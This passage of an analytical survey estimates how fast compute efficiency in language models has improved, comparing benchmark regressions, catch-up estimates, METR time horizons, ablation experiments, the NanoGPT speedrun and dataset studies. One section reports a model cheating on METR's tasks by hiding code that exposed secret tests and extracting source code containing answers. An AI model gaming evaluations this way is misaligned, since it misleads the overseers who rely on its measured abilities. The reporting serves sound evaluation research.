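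The estimate of k comes from model families, which are sets of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same methods and data, so only compute varies. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units.

With k known, each model's capability and training compute give its b. Among the leading models, leaving out those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant while b rises by that much, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

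$$e^{0.297/0.168} = e^{1.77} \approx 6$$

This is about twice the rate estimated from the older loss records. However, it is based on twelve models from a single company, and the estimates differ across the three families. The last two columns below add calculations of how much capability would rise each year if training compute grew fourfold annually (k ln 4), and compute's resulting share of the total.

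| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) | Yearly rise from fourfold compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 0.25 | 45% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 0.28 | 52% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 0.17 | 29% |

In every row, the rise in b and the rise from compute add up to between 0.54 and 0.57 units a year, close to the measured trend of 0.55. The benchmarks constrain this total quite well, but the split between b and compute depends on k. A low k raises the estimated efficiency gain because it attributes more of the total to b and makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. The formula is so sensitive to rounding that the values in the last row would give 28× instead of the 20× the paper reports.

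Ho, Denain and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure least, because it is far above earlier estimates, but they found no good reason to exclude it. Their overall range is therefore 1× to 50× a year. If training compute quadruples every year, compute's share is then anywhere between 26% and 100%.

Using more models to estimate k does not solve the problem. The slope across all models with known compute is 0.22, which lowers the estimated efficiency gain to 2.7× a year (1.1 to 6.5). But this slope is too steep, because later models have better methods as well as more compute, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. Adding the release date to the regression raises the estimate to about 20× a year (7 to 40), but scale and date are correlated, which is also the weakness of the regressions on loss.

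The estimate also depends on which models represent progress. The factor of 6 describes the most capable models at each date. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried the models with the highest b at each date, which make the best use of their compute but may be small. This gave 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. Epoch AI's later view, in Anson Ho's 2026 essay, is similarly broad, with the compute requirement falling by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more.

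### Measuring how fast others catch up

An analyst can avoid k by holding capability fixed and measuring the fall in the compute needed to reach it, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The team measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from a company that tests models, and took its estimates of training compute mainly from Epoch AI.

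The calculation takes a score, say 20 points, and goes through the models that reach it in order of release. It keeps a model only if its training took less compute than that of every earlier model with at least that score. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, and the slope gives the yearly fall. MIRI repeated this for every fifth point of the index from 5 to 60. These are six of the twelve lines:

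| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |

The median of all twelve slopes corresponds to 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights that MIRI's author chose by judgment, gives 57×, which the title rounds to 60×. This average depends heavily on the line for 45 points, without which the same weights give about 25×. That line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but a week is too short for methods to have improved tenfold. Ho, Denain and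 colleagues give a similar warning about GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

Very few models determine each line. Removing one model at a time from the data for 10 points gives results ranging from 1.2× to 10 million× a year. The lines are also not independent, because a cheap and capable model can appear on several of them. Five of the twelve lines end on the same day in September 2025.

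Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Grok 3 and the largest LLaMA 3.1, two models with notoriously inefficient training, caused the high result. MIRI's author removed both and got 44× for the weighted average, while the median stayed at 16×. Shah withdrew the objection but still doubted a method whose answers vary so widely. Part of the problem is that the calculation always selects the lowest compute figure, so the line includes models whose compute was underestimated and usually excludes those whose compute was overestimated. In an early version of the analysis, a few wrong entries in the compute data produced a result of 200×.

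The median of 16× is the better summary, since a single extreme line hardly affects it. It also roughly agrees with the other attempts. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried the same approach in an appendix, using their own capability scale, and found yearly falls from 2× to 400×, with a median near 10×. MIRI's author settled on 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 65.9 in September 2025, and MIRI's author forecast that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall, so the two disagree more about the method than about the next year.

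Some of this fall reflects a shift in compute from training models to running them. MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months apart. The newer model scored higher with a tenth of the training compute. But it reasons at length before answering, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. The comparison includes the reduction in training compute but not the extra compute needed to run the newer model.

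Distillation raises catch-up progress further, since the analyst does not count the large model's compute. MIRI keeps distilled models in the data because it expects developers to use existing models to train new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude them because they want to measure how compute affects frontier models. Including these models lowered their estimate only from 6× to about 5×. This is only weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often do not disclose it and some distilled models were probably in the data from the start.

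Both choices make sense because the two groups ask different questions. Catch-up progress indicates how soon many developers will be able to afford a capability that only the richest can afford now. Frontier progress indicates how much further the leading developer can get with better methods and the same budget. Distillation helps only with catching up, so neither 16× nor 57× belongs in the formula for compute's share of frontier progress. With fourfold growth in compute, using 57× would reduce that share to 26%, partly because it leaves out the compute used to produce the copied models.

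### Training for the test

All these estimates assume that a higher benchmark score reflects a more capable model. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined whether newer models might instead score higher because they have had more practice at the kind of task in the test. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training text, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark results. Unlike cheating with leaked questions, neither method requires showing the model a test question.

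They tested 56 base models (models before any instruction training), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then fitted the accuracy A to

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log F - c) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here F is training compute, r is the score from random guessing and ε is noise. Below the threshold c, extra compute brings no improvement. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, which at first sight suggests substantial software progress.

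Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues correct for this by giving every model the same further training before the test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics exercises. Older models improved a lot, some of them from random guessing, while newer models improved little. Afterwards the newer models' advantage was small and no longer statistically significant. The researchers also compared the best accuracy available at each level of compute before and after November 2023. With the correction, the improvement between the two periods was a sixth of its apparent size.

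Two further experiments suggest that practice is the likely cause. Training only the older models on these exercises gave them an advantage over versions without this training, similar to the advantage newer models had. On HellaSwag and ARC, two benchmarks where the model picks the most probable ending or answer, newer models had no significant advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared when the test no longer required choosing among lettered options, so they seem to have been better at multiple-choice exams without knowing much more.

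Software progress over this period was not necessarily close to zero. Many of the newer models were small for the amount of text they were trained on. LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters nearly matches LLaMA 2 with 70 billion, and the two took similar amounts of compute to train. Under the Chinchilla rule, the smaller model should have been worse, so better methods or data probably made up the difference. Practice on exam questions can also be a kind of progress, because it takes little compute and so saves compute for someone who wants a model that answers them. But that saving is not evidence about abilities the practice didn't cover.

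Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their data. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks on which a major developer had reported a score and from benchmarks on which none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring about selective reporting, but the comparison would not detect gains from practising a common question format. In the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice with MMLU-style questions also removed the gap on HellaSwag and ARC. A skill that transfers in this way raises scores on both groups of benchmarks, leaving little difference between them.

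### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of human work. Its staff pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and take the time that a successful person needs as the difficulty of each task. They run a model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fit a curve to its success rate. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

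$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. This closely resembles the Rosetta Stone formula, but human times supply the difficulties, so the result has a unit that people understand. The two measures also agree fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their capability scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and that a rise of 0.55 units, one year's progress, corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long.

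A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people whose times were measured were new to the tasks, so their times are closer to those of a freelance contractor than to those of an employee who knows the project. Almost all the tasks have a clear goal that a program can check, and models do worse on messier work.

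The measure also has too few long tasks to assess strong models reliably. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few long tasks, a strong model's result depends on a handful of successes and failures.

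In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much can depend on them. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

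| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. The usual rule probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting the attempts as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. An estimate of software's share cannot be more precise than the capability measure behind it. METR relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model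 was not far beyond its competitors.

Later evaluations depend less on this set of tasks. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five chosen tasks, including a contest in training a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to judge. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found continued exponential growth in some capabilities. Models did worse where success requires judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

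Ease of checking is therefore a serious source of bias. Reinforcement learning and automatic testing both work best where a program can check the answer, so benchmarks tend to cover the abilities that developers can improve most easily. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attached the same caution to an estimate based on Anthropic's own benchmark index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, using OpenAI and Google data to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. METR itself expects horizons to vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a shorter horizon in research is unsurprising. Naam's more important claim is that between June and October 2026 the horizon inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly than extrapolated. If that continues, efficiency gains estimated from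 benchmarks will overstate progress in research work, but four months at one company are too few to establish a trend.

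## Retraining old and new methods at several compute budgets

Loss records and benchmark scores cover only the combinations of method and scale that developers chose. Researchers can fill some of the gaps by training models with old and new methods on the same data. This also removes the selection bias that Whitfill described, because the researcher decides which method gets which budget. But these experiments are small, because university groups can rarely afford runs anywhere near the size of a leading developer's.

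### The procedure

The experiments follow roughly the same steps:

1. Fix the training text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the test loss.
2. Train a baseline model, then train it again with one component changed. If the change puts an older component back, the experiment is an ablation.
3. Tune both versions with equal effort.
4. Find the compute at which each version reaches the same loss. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain.
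5. Repeat at several sizes to see whether the ratio changes.

Tuning the methods unequally is the easiest way to get a wrong answer. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, has a different best value for each architecture and model size. An old method will look worse than it was if the researcher runs it with settings chosen for a new one.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and C4, a standard collection of web text. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared them all at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. A model with that loss is very weak, since its uncertainty about the next token is about the same as an even choice among 200 tokens.

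The table lists the gains from individual components. The activation function is a simple nonlinear operation inside each layer, and normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers. The position encoding represents word order, and the optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters.

| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
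| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Place of normalisation | After each operation | Before each operation | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

None of these changes doubles efficiency by itself.

### Gains that do not multiply

If the gains were independent, their product would equal the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. For the full change from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured combined gain was 7.9.

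They attribute this to modern components working well together. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Ablations that start from a modern design have the same bias. As in the two-factor example for the Shapley decomposition, the credit each change receives depends on the order of the changes, but these ablations cover only one order.

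The size of the shortfall depends on whether the gains are taken from fitted scaling laws or directly from the training curves. The gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from scaling laws that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP and extended down to a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. In the training curves, the two gains are 2.7 and 5.9. The combined gain from the four components is then smaller than the product of their separate gains by a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2.7 using the fitted laws. Multiplying ablation results probably overstates the total, but by an uncertain amount.

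Several important changes were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimated gains from the literature: about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (in which each token passes through only part of the network), about 3 for better datasets, and about 1.6 for tokenizers. Multiplied by the 7.9, these give a total gain of about 76 at small scale. The estimate of 22,000 by Ho and colleagues is 290 times as large.

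### How the Transformer's lead grows

To see whether larger budgets could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They used 40 training tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. The largest run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND approximation. They tried eight learning rates at 11 sizes of each architecture in short runs, then fitted a formula for each architecture that gives the best rate for any size. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

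Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from the measured losses and fitted a power law to the rest. The reducible loss fell with compute C as C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer, C^−0.089 for the Retro Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. The lines for the two Transformers are nearly parallel, so they treat the gain from the four components as scale-invariant. The LSTM's line is clearly flatter. According to the fits, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to compute budgets typical of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

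A short derivation explains why a difference in exponents makes the gain grow. Suppose that the reducible loss is aC^−p with the old method and bC^−q with the new one. By definition, the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C:

$$a\,C^{-p} = b\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-q}$$

Solving for f(C) gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1-p/q}$$

If p and q are equal, C disappears from the formula and the gain is constant. If q is larger, the gain rises as a power of compute, without limit. For example, if p/q = 0.65, the exponent is 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.35, or 2.2. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the gain rises by a factor of 4.1^0.35 = 1.64 a year, so an analyst would record 64% yearly growth in efficiency even if nobody invented anything.

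The fitted exponents make p/q about 0.72, which gives yearly growth of 48%. But C in this formula is the old method's budget, and in practice the budgets that grow 4.1-fold a year are for models that use the new method. For those budgets, the exponent is q/p − 1, or 0.39, which gives yearly growth of 73%. Gundlach and colleagues report 63%, between the two.

### The total at 2023 budgets

Gundlach and colleagues extend their lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training budget of a notable model in 2023. At that budget, they get a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The table divides this gain into three parts, and the last column shows each part's share of the logarithm of the total.

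| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's allocation of compute | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

Scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the log gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same method gives a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in a decade. On this evidence, the past decade's research helped developers with large compute budgets far more than those training small models.

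The 3.7 for allocation comes from a calculation rather than from training runs. Gundlach and colleagues assume the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct and calculate how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes. They use the originally published constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues showed to be wrong. The refitted constants give about 2.4. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows what rule they followed. These corrections hardly change the 88%, because the Transformer dominates the total.

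The current total is 3,360, but the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gives 6,930 for the same period. Forethought quotes 21,400 from an earlier version of the study, which extrapolated to 2025 compute budgets, and a gain of 155 at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The later end date explains part of the difference between 21,400 and 3,360, but not the difference between 6,930 and 3,360, which cover the same years.

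### Growth that depends on the reference method

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how the measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the baseline, using a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute, which grows every year. The models' efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of dense Transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network.

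The choice of reference also changes how much of the growth in effective compute is attributed to compute itself. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year and efficiency growing 63%, as in the LSTM comparison, compute's share is ln 4.1/(ln 4.1 + ln 1.63), or 74%. If efficiency does not grow, the share is 100%. Both figures are correct for the same models, because only the LSTM comparison counts the Transformer's increasing lead as efficiency.

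Forethought disputes the estimate of zero. Two other papers it cites estimate the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7 with 10²² FLOP and at 20 with 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both papers the gain increases with compute. If so, the advantage of these models over dense Transformers also grows with budget, and the example needs a different reference method to show no progress. The size of the effect is unsettled, because the larger gain is at the smaller budget and the two estimates therefore can't lie on the same increasing curve. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer recipes for choosing the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but say these recipes came after the period they study.

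### How far the result can be trusted

The experiments extend little more than one order of magnitude above 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the 2023 budget is almost five orders of magnitude above the largest run. Small errors in the exponents produce large errors when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.001 for the exponents but say that tuning, data and the assumed irreducible loss matter more than the noise these intervals measure. They therefore varied the gap between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860.

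That range works out to about 1.8 to 2.6 times a year and includes 22,000, so the experiments are not precise enough to show that Ho and colleagues overestimated the total. They give stronger evidence about where the gain came from, because the two scale-dependent changes contributed most of it throughout the range. Even this conclusion assumes that the power laws continue far beyond the sizes at which anyone has tested an LSTM.

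A more specific worry is that the old method was poorly tuned. LSTMs at this time usually used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with the dropout settings recommended in 2017, its best loss was 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. On their fitted LSTM line, closing that gap would take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the Transformer's whole lead at small scale. They found this problem but may have missed others. For instance, error signals in their runs travel back through at most 32 tokens in the LSTM, compared with 128 in the Transformer.

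The Transformer has also been studied far more than the LSTM. Researchers needed years to work out how to scale it properly, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They mention a similar case with SGD, which long seemed much worse than Adam for training Transformers until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. If better settings made the LSTM's line steeper, the extrapolated total would fall a great deal.

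Some of the errors instead understate progress. The LSTM in these experiments uses the AdamW optimiser and GPT-2's tokenizer, neither of which existed in 2012. A faithful copy of a 2012 system would probably have performed worse, making the measured progress since then larger. The comparison is therefore a better measure of the effect of changing the architecture than of the field's overall progress since 2012.

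Using loss as the measure also leaves out most post-training. All the runs use the same text, so they don't measure what better datasets contributed.

### Two model sizes at Chicago

Sanderson and colleagues ran a similar test on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. These models are larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues, but there are only two sizes and no LSTM. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for a full training run. They counted how many steps each variant needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If a variant never reached that loss, they counted how many steps the baseline needed to reach the variant's best loss.

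| Change | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Transformers use attention to combine information from different tokens. Sparse attention limits this to some of the earlier tokens, and FlashAttention performs the same operations as standard attention in an order that suits the chip's memory.

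The combined gain was close to the product of the individual gains in both models: 3.48 against a product of 3.65 in the smaller model, and 1.80 against 1.92 in the larger. Components interacted much less here than in the fitted results of Gundlach and colleagues. This may be because Sanderson and colleagues added components to a plain baseline, whereas the Retro experiment removed them from a modern one.

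The paper describes the first three changes as compute-independent, but their combined gain falls by almost half when the model roughly doubles in size. If the gain kept shrinking this way, little of it would remain at the scale of a leading model. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model was also trained less relative to its size because both models trained for the same number of steps.

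The evidence that multi-query and sparse attention improve with scale has a different problem, which is that the reported gains don't match the losses. In the larger model, multi-query attention reached a loss of 3.535 and sparse attention reached 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the baseline. Under the stated definition, a variant that beats the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps should have a gain of at least 1, but the reported gains are 0.93 and 0.96. The losses support the conclusion that these methods do better in the larger model, but the exact gains are unreliable.

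Sanderson and colleagues based their estimate for the Transformer on the 2017 paper that introduced it. The smaller version beat the best earlier English-to-German translation system with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of at least 23 times. The larger version matched the best earlier English-to-French system with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of 52 times. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 20 to 50 times, somewhat below the 77 times that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017. The estimates agree reasonably well, given that the two studies use different tasks and different older methods. There is little other evidence on the Transformer's lead from models of realistic size for their time.

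### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides a much longer series of controlled comparisons. Entrants compete for the fastest time to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. They all use eight Nvidia H100 chips. By March 2026, 77 successive records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026). The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that there had been 82 records by the summer, for a total speed-up of 33 times. On average, each record was about 4% faster than the one before.

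A 31-fold gain in 22 months is more than sixfold a year, but researchers developed the methods behind it over a longer period. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas another 3.0 times, and ideas that originated in the contest 1.6 times. Many early records applied techniques that were already several years old, so Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and finds that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

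The contest measures time, which a better method can reduce by needing fewer operations or by getting more operations per second out of the same chips. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the operations in each record run and attributes only a factor of about 1.1 of the 33-fold speed-up to better use of the hardware. Fewer operations would then account for a factor of about 30.

The factor of 1.1 is surprisingly small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions one record that cut the time by 9% just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, and this alone would account for nearly all of the factor. Either other changes used the chips less efficiently and cancelled much of the gain, or the estimate is too low. Still, the contest began with software that was already well optimised, so large savings of this kind were unlikely.

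There was more room for such savings before 2024, and estimates of them differ widely. Gundlach compares the largest GPT-2, which cost up to $50,000 to train in 2019, with a 2024 replication that cost $672. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 10, and fewer operations explain a factor of about 3, which leaves a factor of roughly 2.25 for better use of the chips. The inputs are rough, so the true figure could be close to 1 or several times higher.

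METR also cites an analysis by Whitfill, which estimates that training on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since 2019, compared with Gundlach's estimate of a 75-fold reduction in cost. In both analyses, the number of operations fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or about 33 over seven years. Better use of the hardware accounts for the remaining factor of about 21 in Whitfill's analysis and 2.3 in Gundlach's. Much of this difference probably comes from lower-precision arithmetic, which modern chips perform very quickly. Analysts who hold the chip fixed count its adoption as a software gain, while those who compare prices per operation count it as part of the improvement in hardware.

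The lower figure is more relevant for separating scale from algorithms in real training runs, because a count of operations already includes the effect of higher chip utilisation. Utilisation in large runs also seems to have changed little. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, puts the variation over six years at less than a factor of two.

The 30-fold reduction in operations is harder to reconcile with the total gain of less than 10-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for the components they tested. Their study ends in 2023, so some of the difference comes from methods invented later. But for 2019 to 2023, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* still calculates a 2.85-fold gain from their experiments and a 6.77-fold gain from the speedrun's average rate. Gundlach suspects that entrants have fitted their methods too closely to this one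 contest, but also that the experiments missed some innovations. The second explanation is plausible because the contest's records contain dozens of small changes, while the experiments tested only a handful of components. Together, these changes may have contributed more than the ablations suggest.

Random variation can also inflate this kind of record, since entrants submit only results that beat the previous best. METR (2026) asked AI agents to improve on the record of 85.56 seconds. The agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final versions. Rerunning the final version several times is a useful check on any retraining experiment that selects the best of many attempts.

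Because the contest fixes the model size and target loss, it measures gains at only one scale. A second track with a 350-million-parameter model offers a limited check on scale. Gains are similar on the two tracks, though slightly larger for the smaller model. This fits the finding that most improvements to a Transformer don't depend strongly on scale, but the contest is poorly suited to finding exceptions, because a method that only helps large models would never set a record. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the winning techniques not to work at larger scale, but others do. The Muon optimiser, which set the third record, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two far larger Chinese models.

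## Separating better data from better algorithms

Neither the regressions on published records nor the retraining experiments separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Ho and colleagues mention textbook-style examples and the removal of uninformative documents as ways to train good models on less data. But the records they used contain no information about text quality, so their regression counts any such gain as algorithmic progress.

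### Comparing datasets without loss

Loss works well for comparing two architectures trained on the same text, but poorly for comparing two datasets. A model trained on encyclopedia articles predicts encyclopedia articles better than one trained on forum posts does, and the reverse is true for forum posts, so the result depends largely on the test text. Testing each model on text held back from its own dataset doesn't help, because some text is easier to predict. A dataset full of repeated boilerplate would give a low loss but a bad model. Gundlach and colleagues give this dependence on the dataset as a reason for not testing data in their experiments.

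Researchers therefore compare datasets by benchmark scores. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, and changed only the data. The table shows the results for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Each score is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Dataset | Score |
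|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline (their own) | 44.1 |

Much of DCLM-Baseline's lead comes from a simple classifier that keeps the 10% of web documents most similar to a set of good examples. In one comparison, changing those examples from Wikipedia articles to a mixture of instruction-following examples and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations raised the score from 35.7 to 41.0.

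That mixture consists largely of questions and answers, so some of the gain may come from practice for the test, the effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues removed passages that matched questions from two of the benchmarks and found that scores did not fall. Leaked questions are therefore an unlikely explanation, but removing them does not test whether practice with the format raised scores.

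Datasets that produce better models at small scale also tend to do so at large scale. Across ten ways of building a dataset, results at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 412 million parameters and 0.98 with results at 2.8 billion. However, the compute saved by using a better dataset can grow or shrink with scale even when the ranking of the datasets stays the same.

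### A grid of recipes and datasets

Separating the effects of data and algorithms requires an experiment that varies both. Patel and Han did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which was heavily filtered from a far larger web crawl.

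They trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, all with the same tokenizer and maximum input length. At each budget they tried several model sizes and chose the one with the lowest held-out loss, which is a fair comparison because the models being compared used the same dataset. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and calculated compute-equivalent gains from the scores.

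| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
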